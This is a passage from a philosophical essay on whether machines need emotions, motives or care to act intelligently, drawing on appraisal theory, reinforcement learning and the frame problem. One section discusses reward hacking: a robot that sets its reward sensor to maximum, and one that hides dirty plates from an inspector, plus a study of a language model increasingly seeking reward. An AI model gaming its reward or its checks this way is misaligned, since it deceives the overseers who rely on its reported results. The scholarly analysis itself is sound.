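The evidence is less tidy than the table. Disgust hardly depends on having a plan, since bad milk disgusts even people who had no plans to use it. Oatley and Johnson-Laird chose these five emotions because people in different cultures seemed to recognise the same facial expressions for them, and they expected the number to change with further research. They also distinguished the mode that a signal produces from a full emotion, which in adults typically includes bodily changes, a distinctive feeling and a conscious evaluation of what has happened. By their standard, a machine with only the signals would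 have the mechanism for switching modes but not full emotions.

### Appraisal

The deer's wolf, the novice's computer and a late train all interrupt something, but they produce different emotions. Psychologists who study appraisal try to explain which emotion a situation will produce. The Stoics had a related idea much earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they took emotions to be judgements that give value to things incidental to virtue.

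Richard Lazarus distinguished primary appraisal, in which a person judges whether anything is at stake for them, from secondary appraisal, in which they judge what they can do about it. If a train passenger sees a man lift her suitcase from the rack, for example, she judges both whether she might lose it and whether she can stop him. Klaus Scherer divided appraisal into a sequence of checks, most of which can happen quickly and without awareness.

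The sudden movement catches her attention, and she registers that the suitcase is hers and contains her work. Scherer called this the check for relevance. She then takes in what the event implies. The man seems to be doing it on purpose, and the train is about to stop, so she has only seconds. Next, she considers her ability to cope and judges that she can reach him before the doors open. Finally, she compares what he is doing with her standards and finds it wrong. These judgments make her angry. Her attention fixes on the man, her heart beats faster and she gets ready to confront him.

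A different result on one check changes the emotion. If the man has a knife, she can no longer cope by confronting him, so she becomes afraid and keeps her distance. If she notices her own suitcase further along the rack, she no longer has a reason to be angry and may feel embarrassed instead. In Scherer's model, each result begins to change her body, attention and readiness to act before the later checks are complete, and an emotion is the period in which these components are synchronized.

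Nico Frijda put more weight on the readiness to act. He thought that emotions serve a person's concerns, the things they are disposed to care about, and that the readiness an emotion brings tends to take precedence over whatever else the person is doing. This is close to Simon's interrupt, but Frijda also explained what triggers it. His theory is specific enough to program, and Allen and Bench-Capon used it in *Multiple Agents With Emotional Behaviour in The Blocks World* to design several simulated agents that move toy blocks.

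There is good evidence that how people evaluate an event affects their emotional response. In a 1964 experiment, Lazarus and his colleagues showed people the same film of a painful initiation rite with different soundtracks. Viewers had stronger skin responses when the soundtrack stressed the pain, and weaker ones when it denied the pain or described the rite in a detached, scholarly way. The evidence for particular checks is less secure, because much of it comes from asking people to describe past emotions. People may say that they blamed someone when they were angry just because blame is part of what they mean by "anger".

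Beaudoin and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that the mourner's thoughts return even when there is nothing new to evaluate. They think that old motives becoming active again often explains this better than a new appraisal does. An appraisal theorist could answer that remembering the dead person starts a new appraisal. Even if it does, that does not explain why the memory keeps coming back.

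### Emotions as constructions

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs each episode of emotion by using concepts, learned mostly from the surrounding culture, to make sense of sensations from the body. She rejects the view that fear and anger are built-in programs set off by the right trigger. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017) she recalls a date with a man who did not much interest her. Her face flushed and her stomach fluttered, and she decided she must be attracted to him after all. When she got home she was sick, and she spent the following days in bed with flu. She thinks the attraction was real while it lasted, and that her brain had constructed it from the symptoms of flu.

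Barrett argues that no single pattern in the body, face or brain occurs in all cases of anger and only in those. She and her colleagues asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of faces by emotion, and the piles they made did not match the categories that Western researchers expected. Results like this weaken the evidence from facial expressions that Oatley and Johnson-Laird relied on. The mind could still have modes, even if they don't match any culture's emotion words or facial expressions.

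The two approaches overlap, because the passenger on the train also has to interpret what is going on. They differ over whether evaluation sets off an emotion or is part of how the brain makes one. Beaudoin and colleagues cite the psychologist Agnes Moors's observation that constructionists and some appraisal theorists deny that emotion is a useful concept for a control mechanism. These theorists accept that people have emotional episodes but think more general processes produce them. If they are right, asking what function fear serves is misleading, much like asking what function storms serve for the atmosphere.

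Barrett accepts that animals have pleasant and unpleasant feelings and can be calm or agitated, but doubts that they have the concepts needed for fear. Her theory has the odd consequence that the deer would interrupt its meal and run for its life without having an emotion in her sense.

### Does the job require an emotion?

According to *Analysis of a model of emotions*, a number of these theorists claim that a machine with needs, limited power and a dangerous environment would have to be emotional to survive. In *Emotion*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky argued that any goal that lasts long enough will conflict with others, so a long project needs some defence against competing interests. He thought the resulting conflicts were likely to produce emotional reactions, and he suspected that the real question was whether machines could be intelligent without emotions.

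Meeting both of Simon's requirements for an interrupt system is not enough to show that a machine has emotions. A laptop with a low battery meets them, and hardly anyone would say that it is afraid. While its owner writes a letter, a small program keeps checking the charge. When the charge falls below a threshold, the computer suspends its other work, saves everything to disk and switches itself off. It resumes the work once someone plugs it in. The laptop is even responding to the kind of need that Simon compared to hunger.

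Sloman himself later criticised this inference in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), complaining that many readers had misunderstood the 1981 paper. He and Croucher had argued that the mechanisms an intelligent robot needs would make emotional states possible as a side effect, which does not mean that intelligence requires emotion. A smoke alarm sensitive enough to catch every fire will sometimes go off when someone burns the toast, but the false alarms do nothing to prevent fires. Sloman found a similar mistake in Damasio's reasoning about frontal lobe injuries, which may damage something that emotion and intelligence both depend on.

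Sloman also thinks that the ambiguity of the word "emotion" obscures the problem. If it covers every goal and preference, the claim that intelligence needs emotion is trivially true. If it means a state in which one part of the mind disrupts another, intelligence does not require it, and such states often interfere with sensible decisions. *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021) gives the example of a professional investor who may have a strong motive to close a million-dollar deal without feeling anything we would call an emotion.

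Even the side effect may not be inevitable. Thrashing depends on a system's workload and capacity, so a machine that is very fast compared with the events around it could examine each alarm more carefully and have fewer disturbances. It could also dedicate some of its processors to monitoring. Simon's point about coordination restricts how far this can help, because the machine would still have to coordinate those processors with the rest of the system when deciding what to do next. But the argument shows only that machines with tight limits are prone to emotional states, and engineers can loosen those limits.

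A functionalist, who holds that mental states are defined by what they do, can accept all of this and still argue that the laptop is an unfair test, because its organisation is too simple for it to feel anything. In *Emotions*, a message to an online discussion group, Sloman (1990) said that feeling an emotion requires further mechanisms that let a system monitor its own states. He thought that the full range of human feelings, including nausea, would also require a body like ours or a simulation of its feedback. But he thought a nearly disembodied intelligence with the right organisation could still be excited at the prospect of a mathematical discovery and disappointed when the proof failed.

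This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the original inference from needing an interrupt to needing feeling, because the laptop can interrupt its work without monitoring itself in this way. The functionalist also has to specify how much monitoring is enough. An engineer could make the laptop log its own interruptions and adjust its threshold accordingly, and few people would think it felt anxious.

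A non-functionalist may object that the laptop's interrupt does not matter to the laptop, whereas something is going badly for the deer when it is terrified. The low battery is a problem only for the owner, and an engineer chose the number that gives it priority over the letter. On this view, a system's priorities are concerns only if the system has feelings.

If this means that an interrupt must be felt to control behaviour, the laptop is a counterexample. Feeling may not be sufficient either, since the patients in the grip-force study had an emotional response to the money that apparently did not control what they did. The objection is more plausible as a claim about whose interests an interrupt serves. It would then limit a machine's agency but not its performance, since a machine could deal with every emergency on time without being any better or worse off itself.

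Even so, the investor's case suggests that something can matter to a person without their having a feeling about it at the time. The money may matter because of what the investor expects to feel later, or because it will help other people. The laptop has no such concerns behind its threshold. A more elaborate scheduler would not supply them, because a scheduler only sets the order in which a system attends to the goals it already has.

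## Can a reward signal serve as a motive?

Simon's scheduler puts goals in order, but the goals must come from outside it. AI engineers often supply a goal through a numerical reward signal. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, studies how a system can learn from such signals by trial and error. If a number could serve as a motive, a machine might want things without emotions or a living body.

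### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement learning*, Haas's guide for philosophers, gives the examples of a baby plover that learns to survive by hopping around and a newcomer who finds her way around London with a map and some trial and error. Researchers describe both in the same terms. The learner is in some state, such as a street corner, and takes an action, such as turning left. It then receives a reward, which can be zero or negative, and enters a new state. Its task is to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that brings the most reward over time.

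The best action may bring no reward at first. Suppose a robot mouse starts each run in a hall. If it turns left, it finds a crumb worth 1 unit of reward and the run ends. If it turns right, it enters a pantry and gets nothing, but it can then open a box of cheese worth 10. A mouse that considered only the next reward would always turn left.

Many systems therefore estimate the value of each action, which is the total reward they can expect from that point on. One common method, Q-learning, corrects these estimates using a prediction error:

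prediction error = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (value of the action just taken).

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive if the action turned out better than the estimate and negative if it turned out worse. Suppose γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at zero, and the mouse adds half of each error to the estimate. The table shows what happens if the mouse turns right and opens the box on every run.

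| Run | Error on turning right | New value of turning right | Error on opening the box | New value of opening the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many runs | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

On the first run, turning right seems worthless. On the second, the mouse expects something good in the pantry that the turn leads to, so some of the credit for the cheese passes back to the turn, which is then worth 2.25, already more than the crumb.

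Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes DQN, a program that combined this method with a neural network and reached human-level performance on Atari games. The states were the pixels on the screen, the actions were joystick moves, and the reward was the change in score.

Experiments on monkeys in the 1990s suggested that brains use a similar prediction error. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons while monkeys received drops of juice. At first, the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. The prediction error is likewise positive when a reward is unexpected, zero when it is expected and negative when an expected reward fails to arrive.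 This makes dopamine look like a teaching signal. Berridge holds that it produces "wanting", and it could do both.

### Reward is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimise its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember the places. It may even have to bluff other squirrels about where they are. The squirrel's reward depends only on its hunger, but it needs these abilities to get much of that reward.

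Their main evidence was AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had tried to program openings, tactics and endgames separately and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned all of these together, and discovered new openings, from the win-or-loss reward alone.

On this view, the motive comes first and intelligence develops to serve it, so the hypothesis doesn't support the idea that intelligence alone yields agency. It does suggest an answer to whether intelligence could develop without motivation, which the studies of brain-damaged patients left open. If Silver and colleagues are right, a system needs something like a motive to become intelligent by trial and error, whether or not it still needs one afterwards.

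Silver and colleagues acknowledged that board games are much simpler than a forest, and they did not guarantee that a system could learn from reward quickly enough in a complicated world. Language models then acquired a wide range of skills mainly by imitating human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently, but argue that it cannot take a machine far beyond what people already know. They argue that even reward can hold a machine back if it comes from human experts who judge an action before seeing its results. For example, an expert might reject a recipe for a cake that would have been delicious.

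"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happens. For example, someone could eat a cake and report whether it was tasty. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a single reward, and the user's satisfaction would help adjust that combination over time. This could make a machine more capable, but its goal would still come from the user.

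In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to combining all of an agent's objectives into one number. If an animal's reward simply added food and water together, enough food would make up for dying of thirst. Silver and colleagues had pointed out that one number can represent many kinds of trade-off. A reward that falls steeply as either need becomes severe would avoid this problem. However, someone has to choose the trade-off in advance, and a system that learns only the combined number may have to start again if the priorities change.

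### A minimal standard of agency

Like most computer scientists, Silver and colleagues call their systems agents without arguing that the term applies. Butlin does argue for it, but he considers only the most basic kind of agency and leaves aside people's plans, emotions and reflection on their motives.

He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an inner state because of what that state indicates. For example, a bird pecks at red pellets, finds them palatable and learns to peck whenever its visual system registers one. Its inner state now causes the pecking partly because that state correlates with the presence of red pellets.

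Butlin thinks this standard is too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program from 2012, learned to label photographs through supervised learning. For each picture, it produced a label and then received the correct one, and the training procedure adjusted its connections to reduce the error. AlexNet came to answer "panda" because of an inner pattern that correlates with pandas, so it meets Dretske's conditions. It has a function, as a heart does, but it does not seem to pursue any goal.

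DQN differs from AlexNet in two ways. It receives only the change in the score, not the correct move. Its moves also affect which states come next, whereas AlexNet's answers don't affect which picture it sees next. To score well, DQN has to learn to make moves because of where they lead, as the robot mouse does when it passes up the crumb. Butlin holds that something is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce some of its outputs in this way, through a process sensitive to their later consequences for reward.

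His standard sorts some borderline cases as follows.

| System | Agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | It has not learned its responses |
| Planner with a ready-made model of its surroundings | No | It calculates but does not learn |
| Program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally no | Its choices do not change the situation it faces next |
| DQN with learning switched off after training | Yes | Its moves still result from the right kind of learning |
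| Program trained by supervised learning to copy DQN | No | Its own learning took no account of where moves lead |

The last two systems might make identical moves in every game, yet only one of them would be acting. Butlin accepts this because he thinks whether a move counts as an action depends on its history. On his view, even an exact replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent straight away. That is hard to believe, since the replica could immediately walk and talk. The distinction also would not help an observer predict what either program will do, so Butlin's standard concerns agency and places no limit on performance.

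In a later article, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that some learners do more than meet the minimum. He thinks systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. One such program, R-Max, records what each action has led to, calculates several steps ahead and picks the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires a similar ability for any agency at all, since it defines an agent as something that can model the results of its possible actions. R-Max seems to meet this definition, but DQN probably does not, because it stores how well each move tends to turn out, not what the move leads to.

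Butlin's account gives a clear sense in which a game-playing program has a goal and AlexNet does not. But he says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, and a system can meet his standard regardless of where its reward came from or whether the reward matters to it.

### Desire as a kind of reward

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) uses reward to explain desire. Desires usually move people to act and bring pleasure when satisfied. They also affect learning, because people tend to repeat what got them something they wanted. Schroeder argued that this connection with learning is what makes a state a desire. Roughly, to want something is to treat it as a reward, which means that representing it as having happened contributes to the signal that drives learning.

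On Schroeder's theory, a mother can want her son to pass an exam even if she never acts on that desire. She cannot affect the result, but the news that he has passed produces a reward signal in her brain, which strengthens some of her habits of thought and behaviour. The theory therefore accounts well for Milligan's examples of wishes that nobody can act on. It is also consistent with the patients in the grip-force study still wanting the money, provided that winning it would have affected what they learned.

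One objection is that learning changes what someone will do later, whereas a desire explains what they are doing now. If a brain injury stopped a man from learning anything from rewards but he still reached for water whenever he was thirsty, most people would say he wanted the water. Schroeder treats the nature of desire as something for science to discover, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. He identifies desire with the brain's reward system because he thinks that system causes both the urge to act and the pleasure.

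That argument is reasonable for people, in whom the three effects normally occur together, but it is less helpful for machines, because engineers can build one effect without the others. DQN learns from points, so in a loose sense it treats points as a reward. But Schroeder requires the system to represent what it treats as a reward, and DQN's learning rule receives the change in the score from outside. A kitchen robot would be a better candidate if part of it recognised that the plates were clean and produced the reward as a result.

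The theory also seems to imply that DQN would lose any desires it had when its engineers switched off its learning, even though it would go on playing just as well. Butlin would still call it an agent, so anyone who accepted both views would have to say that a machine can act for a goal without wanting anything.

### Does a trained system seek its reward?

In many reinforcement learners, reward is just a quantity in the rule that adjusts the system's connections. It can make the computation that led to it more likely to recur in similar situations even if the system doesn't represent reward. Researchers often describe these learners as trying to get as much reward as they can, but some AI safety researchers conclude from this mechanism that we should not expect trained systems to want reward.

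*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known example in which engineers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Evolution offers a looser parallel, since it favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people want food, sex and company much more than they want as many descendants as possible.

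The distinction would matter if the kitchen robot found a switch that set its cleanliness reading to the maximum. A robot that wanted reward would flip the switch and leave the plates dirty. A robot whose training had strengthened only habits directed at dirty plates would have no motive to touch the switch, and one that wanted clean plates would have a reason to leave it alone.

Critics of this argument reply that training may favour systems that do want reward. Suppose the robot's inspector never looks in the cupboards. A robot that works out what the inspector rewards will hide the dirty plates there and, with less effort, score as well as one that washes them. Whenever the system is rewarded for something other than doing the task, one that understands the reward can do better than one that cares about the task. Defenders answer that training favours such systems only if these cases arise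 during training and the system tries the shortcut.

Whether reward serves as a motive therefore depends on the system and how people train it. R-Max seeks reward in a fairly literal sense, because it calculates how much reward each plan will bring and chooses accordingly. DQN also chooses actions by estimating future reward. A system that has only learned which action to take in each situation need not contain any such estimate. Højmark and colleagues found that one language model increasingly did what it believed would earn reward as its training went on, although their test could not show whether it valued reward for its own sake.

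A reward signal is not automatically a motive. It is often closer to an upbringing, which shapes what someone wants without being what they want. If a trained system has a motive, it is a state left by training that meets Smith's definition of a desire.

### Who chooses the reward?

Another objection is that the goal belongs to the engineer, because the engineer picks the reward. That alone cannot keep the goal from being the system's own, since people's first desires came from evolution and are still theirs.

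An engineer can change a machine's reward far more easily than evolution can change a squirrel's. Silver and colleagues imagine a machine that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand the tides, persuade people to help, invent new technology and set up a company. They use the example to show that almost any reward could lead to intelligence. If so, the engineer could have chosen square pebbles and produced a machine just as clever. We could learn very little about the machine's purpose from its intelligence, and the machine would be no worse off if the engineer switched its reward from round pebbles to square ones.

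Even the difference between reward and punishment can be arbitrary. Suppose a machine that runs indefinitely receives +1 when it does well and −1 when it does badly. If an engineer adds 5 to both rewards, the machine receives 6 and 4 instead. Every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change, but the machine never receives a negative reward again. It would be odd to say that the engineer had ended its suffering, so a negative reward cannot be painful just because it is negative. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk on this problem, Butlin starts from the idea that experiences feel good or bad because they represent things as good or bad, and asks what features a state would need to do that.

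People also seem to have some influence over what they find rewarding. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) criticise theories of learning from dopamine for treating an animal as a "purely reactive recipient of rewards and punishments". They think the brain alternates between choosing a goal and pursuing it. People weigh costs and benefits carefully while choosing, but once they commit, progress towards the goal releases dopamine and becomes rewarding in itself, even if the goal is trivial. This would explain why airline passengers play solitaire for hours and why exercise machines have progress meters.

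If this is right, someone who takes up a goal changes what they find rewarding. A machine that could do the same would have a better claim to goals of its own than the pebble collector does, but it would still need some standard for choosing among goals. O'Reilly and colleagues link each goal to an outcome that matters emotionally, so their theory assumes that some things already matter to the person.

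### Rewards that depend on need

The pebble machine never has enough pebbles, whereas a squirrel that has just eaten has little use for another nut. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a theory, called homeostatic reinforcement learning, that explains the difference. They assumed that the body has a set point for each quantity it must regulate, such as blood sugar. The further the quantity is from its set point, the stronger the animal's drive, and reward is the amount by which an action reduces that drive:

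reward = drive before − drive after.

Suppose an animal has a set point of 10, and its drive is the square of its distance from that point. At level 4, it is 6 units short, so its drive is 36. A meal worth 2 units raises the level to 6, which reduces the drive from 36 to 16 and gives a reward of 20.

| Level before the meal | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
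| 4 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is very rewarding to a starving animal, slightly rewarding to a peckish one and unpleasant to one that is full. The reward depends on the state of the body, so nobody has to adjust it by hand. The theory also explains why a pile of nuts doesn't help a thirsty animal. If the animal's total drive is the sum of the squared distances of food and water from their ideal levels, extra food leaves the water part unchanged, and too much food increases the total.

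Food takes time to reach the blood, so an animal that waited for its blood sugar to change might not connect the reward with what it had eaten. Keramati and Gutkin suggested that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a mouthful will nourish the body. This could explain why animals work less for food that goes directly into the stomach, and why something that tastes nourishing but isn't can still be rewarding.

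They also proved that an animal can look after its body by pursuing reward, as long as it discounts the future. Without discounting, the rewards simply add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that went hungry for a week and then ate would collect exactly as much as one that ate at once. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total over an unlimited future becomes

total reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of all later drives).

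The animal cannot change its starting drive, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping its later drives low, which is the same task as staying close to the set points.

This theory gives a better answer to the objection that rewards are arbitrary. An animal will die if its body strays too far from its set points, so they are not just numbers that someone happened to choose. Zero also has a definite meaning, since the reward is positive when the body moves closer to its set points and negative when it moves further away.

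A programmer could, however, write the same equations into a simulated animal, with a set point of 10 or 10,000. The simulated animal would learn to eat when its level was low and stop when it reached the set point. But it might not need food in the way a squirrel does, because a variable in a program may have no connection with whether the program keeps running. Homeostatic reward explains how a need could direct learning, but the equations work just as well without a real need.

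### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity, rather than hunger, leads a well-fed child to open every cupboard in the house. Machines need something similar because random movement may never lead the robot mouse to cheese behind a hundred doors. Without a reward, it has nothing to learn from. Silver and Sutton mention curiosity as one way to help a system discover new behaviour and avoid getting stuck in a poor routine.

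A simple method is to reward the system for being surprised. It predicts what it will observe after each action, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

curiosity reward = (what it observed − what it predicted)².

A new room is rewarding at first because the system predicts it badly. As the system learns what the room contains, its errors and its reward both shrink, so it gets more reward by moving on. It therefore explores without anyone telling it where to go.

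The method fails when something is impossible to predict. Suppose a machine watches coin tosses, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, so it is wrong by 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.25 on every toss, forever. A television showing random pictures has the same effect. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put one in a virtual maze and let a curious agent change the channel. The agent learned to reach its goal much more slowly, because it could always get another surprise from the television.

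One remedy is to ignore anything the system cannot affect, such as leaves blowing in the wind, but this does not help with the television, because the agent holds the remote control. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested rewarding a machine for improving its predictions instead of for getting them wrong. The machine then gets no reward from the coin, because its error is 0.25 both before and after the toss, but it still gets one from a room it is learning about. However, the machine has to measure its own progress, which is difficult when it learns slowly or its observations vary a lot.

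A designer can use one line of arithmetic to make a machine curious, so that it keeps acting when nobody has given it a task. The same behaviour seemed earlier to be a sign that a dog has goals of its own, but the machine in front of the television shows how little it may involve. That machine does not watch in order to find anything out, and no amount of watching will make it stop. A person who realised the pictures were random would probably get bored and leave, unless they had some other reason to stay.

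## Must a system care about something to tell what is relevant?

A curious machine may watch random pictures forever because nothing in it registers that they don't matter. Every intelligent system has a version of this problem, since it can consider only a few of the things it knows or perceives. Some philosophers argue that only a being that cares about something can tell which of these are relevant. If they are right, a machine that cares about nothing would not only lack goals of its own but also do badly at ordinary tasks, and experiments could test whether it does.

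### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969 as a difficulty for robots that reason in logic. Suppose a robot moves a cup from a table to a shelf. It can infer from its rules that the cup is now on the shelf, but not that the wall is still white or the door still shut. A programmer could add a statement for every fact that each action doesn't change, but with 100 actions and 1,000 facts that would take nearly 100,000 statements. Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless an action changes them.

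Philosophers use the name for a broader problem that these methods don't solve. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) describes it as the difficulty of explaining how a system could, without magic, think and act in ways that fit what is relevant in its context. If the cup is full, moving it might spill tea on the books below. The robot may have all the information it needs to work this out, but it must first pick out the facts about the tea and the books and ignore others, such as the colour of the wall.

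*Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, 2006), an interview with the philosopher John Haugeland, discusses an example Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed in 1960. A program has to translate "The box was in the pen" into a language with different words for a playpen and a fountain pen. A human translator knows that a box won't fit inside a fountain pen. The program could store the sizes of these objects, but it would still have to discover that size is relevant here.

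A system could try combinations of facts until one settled the question. Suppose it stores 1,000 facts and checks a million combinations a second. It would get through all the pairs in half a second and all the groups of three in under three minutes, but the groups of five would take about three months. A fixed rule about boxes and pens would not help much either. If the previous sentence is "They never found the microfilm", the box may be small enough to fit inside a fountain pen.

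### Dreyfus on needs

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s, made relevance central to his case against the artificial intelligence of the time. He published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and reissued it in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he recalls that Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, expected a few million facts to give a computer common sense, whereas Dreyfus thought the hard part was knowing which facts were relevant.

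Minsky suggested grouping facts into "frames", which describe typical situations such as a birthday party. A program at a party would consult the party frame and ignore the rest. But the program would first have to recognise that it was at a party. Dreyfus argued that it would need a second frame to do this, a third to select the second, and so on without end. In his view, programmers had avoided the problem by building "micro-worlds", artificial settings in which they had decided beforehand what could matter.

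Dreyfus drew his alternative from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. In this account, people who are familiar with a situation notice what is important in it without first having to sort through neutral facts. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom and attends to the marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, the windows stand out as something to open. The teacher never has to work out that writing "open windows" on the board won't open them, because experience has already shaped what the teacher notices.

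Dreyfus used Walter Freeman's research on rabbits to explain how experience could do this. When a hungry rabbit sniffs around and finds food, the active connections in its brain grow stronger according to how well the food satisfied its need. The next time it smells a carrot, its brain responds to the smell as something to eat, without first identifying a carrot and then looking up what carrots are for. In a note, Dreyfus added that the rabbit would also need reinforcement learning to master the movements of approaching and eating the carrot. So his account uses much the same learning rule as the robot mouse, but the rabbit's hunger determines what counts as success.

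He thought such learning could handle even cases where almost anything might matter. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey, past races and rivals. Occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. An experienced bettor who comes across such a fact can recognise its importance, though no list of factors would have included it.

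Dreyfus concluded that a program could learn to act intelligently in the human world only if it included a model of a body very like ours, with our needs, desires, pleasures, pains and culture. He thought no one had any chance of building one. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, set a similar requirement for neural networks meant to learn human-like associations from their own experience. It treated networks whose trainers specify the associations as a different case, an exception that later became important.

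Dreyfus's predictions about particular skills have a mixed record. *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, a chapter of his book, observed that computers did best at abstract logic and worst at language and at abilities we share with animals, such as recognising patterns. This described the machines of the time well. But according to The New York Review of Books, he also expected early successes to run out as tasks became more complex. His doubts about chess turned out to be wrong. Papert (1968) used the headings "Computers Can't Play Chess" and "Nor Can Dreyfus" for consecutive sections of *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

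### Haugeland on giving a damn

Haugeland made a more specific prediction in a 1979 paper on natural language. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland’s understanding*, quotes its best-known line: "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Haugeland thought that understanding a story takes common sense, a grasp of how the situation develops, and a personal involvement that computers lack.

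*The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, retells Haugeland's main example. A friend of his kept a white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans, pulled out the rat and got a round of applause. German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that to choose correctly, a translator must appreciate how embarrassing the incident was, and that this requires a sense of oneself that such incidents can compromise. If he is right, a computer without this sense would choose the right word only by luck.

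The translator does need to recognise embarrassment, but it is less clear that recognising embarrassment requires being able to feel it. A person who has never felt jealous can learn from novels and friends when other people do, and the confidence trickster at the party read a newcomer's discomfort without sympathy. Haugeland could answer that the trickster has felt uncomfortable himself at some time. He probably has, but that makes caring part of how he learned to read people, and he need not care each time he reads someone.

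In the later interview, Haugeland applied the idea to science. Theories rule out some possible observations, so a theory and an experiment can conflict. Someone who didn't give a damn about these conflicts could not be a scientist, because resolving them drives research. When years of effort fail to resolve a conflict, a scientist has to consider giving up the whole theory. This suggests that a machine without commitments might calculate very well and still be unable to do research, because it would have no reason to be troubled by a result that didn't fit.

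Haugeland said he knew of no argument that the old symbolic programs could never, in principle, solve the problem of relevance, though he thought their failure showed that the approach was misguided. But he was "quite confident" that computational machines cannot take responsibility for what they value and do.

### De Sousa on emotion

In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), Ronald de Sousa proposed that emotions select what is relevant. Any set of beliefs has infinitely many consequences, and logic does not determine which of them are worth drawing. On his account, emotions do this by temporarily controlling what a person notices, which questions they ask and which options they consider. Once Othello is jealous, for example, he treats his wife's missing handkerchief as the most important fact he knows and does not consider innocent explanations. If de Sousa is right, a being without emotions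 should get lost in pointless inferences or fail to settle on anything. Elliot's trouble with judging which considerations mattered fits this prediction quite well.

Dylan Evans examined the proposal in *The Search Hypothesis of Emotion* (2002). In his version, emotions keep people from getting lost in endless searches for the best answer. He argued that this can only describe what emotions typically do, not define emotion, and that nobody can assess it without first saying what emotions are. A chess program, for example, stops examining a line of play when the position looks hopeless. If anything that cuts off a search counts as an emotion, the program has emotions and de Sousa's claim is true by definition. But if an emotion has to involve a bodily change or a feeling, the program cuts off searches without emotion.

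De Sousa's proposal also seems to assume part of what it should explain. Jealousy made the handkerchief salient, but Othello first had to take Iago's hints to be about his marriage. In Scherer's theory of appraisal, the check for relevance comes before the others, so a person has already picked something out as relevant when the emotion begins. Simon's interrupts have the same limitation, since the deer must detect the wolf before anything can make it run. An emotion can keep someone's attention on a threat and help them search for an escape, but a quicker and cruder process, which may not need to be emotional, has to detect the threat first.

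### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith developed Haugeland's ideas with modern neural networks in mind. His book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which is deliberate thought that is based on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. A system with judgment would have to distinguish its representations from the world and care whether they were true to it.

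Suppose a hospital program calculates a dose of medicine from a patient's recorded weight, and someone has typed 7 kilograms instead of 70. A reckoning system accepts the record and calculates the correct dose for 7 kilograms. A nurse is concerned about the patient, so she checks the record against the grown man in the bed. An engineer could add a rule that flags improbable weights, but Cantwell Smith would say that the rule only extends the reckoning, and that it would miss another kind of mistake.

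He expected reckoning to become extremely powerful, and worried that people would therefore trust it with work that needs judgment. He thought the methods in use were not leading towards judgment, but did not rule out that a machine could someday have it. The nearest thing to a test of his view is a task whose description turns out not to fit the situation, because a system without judgment would be expected to carry on anyway.

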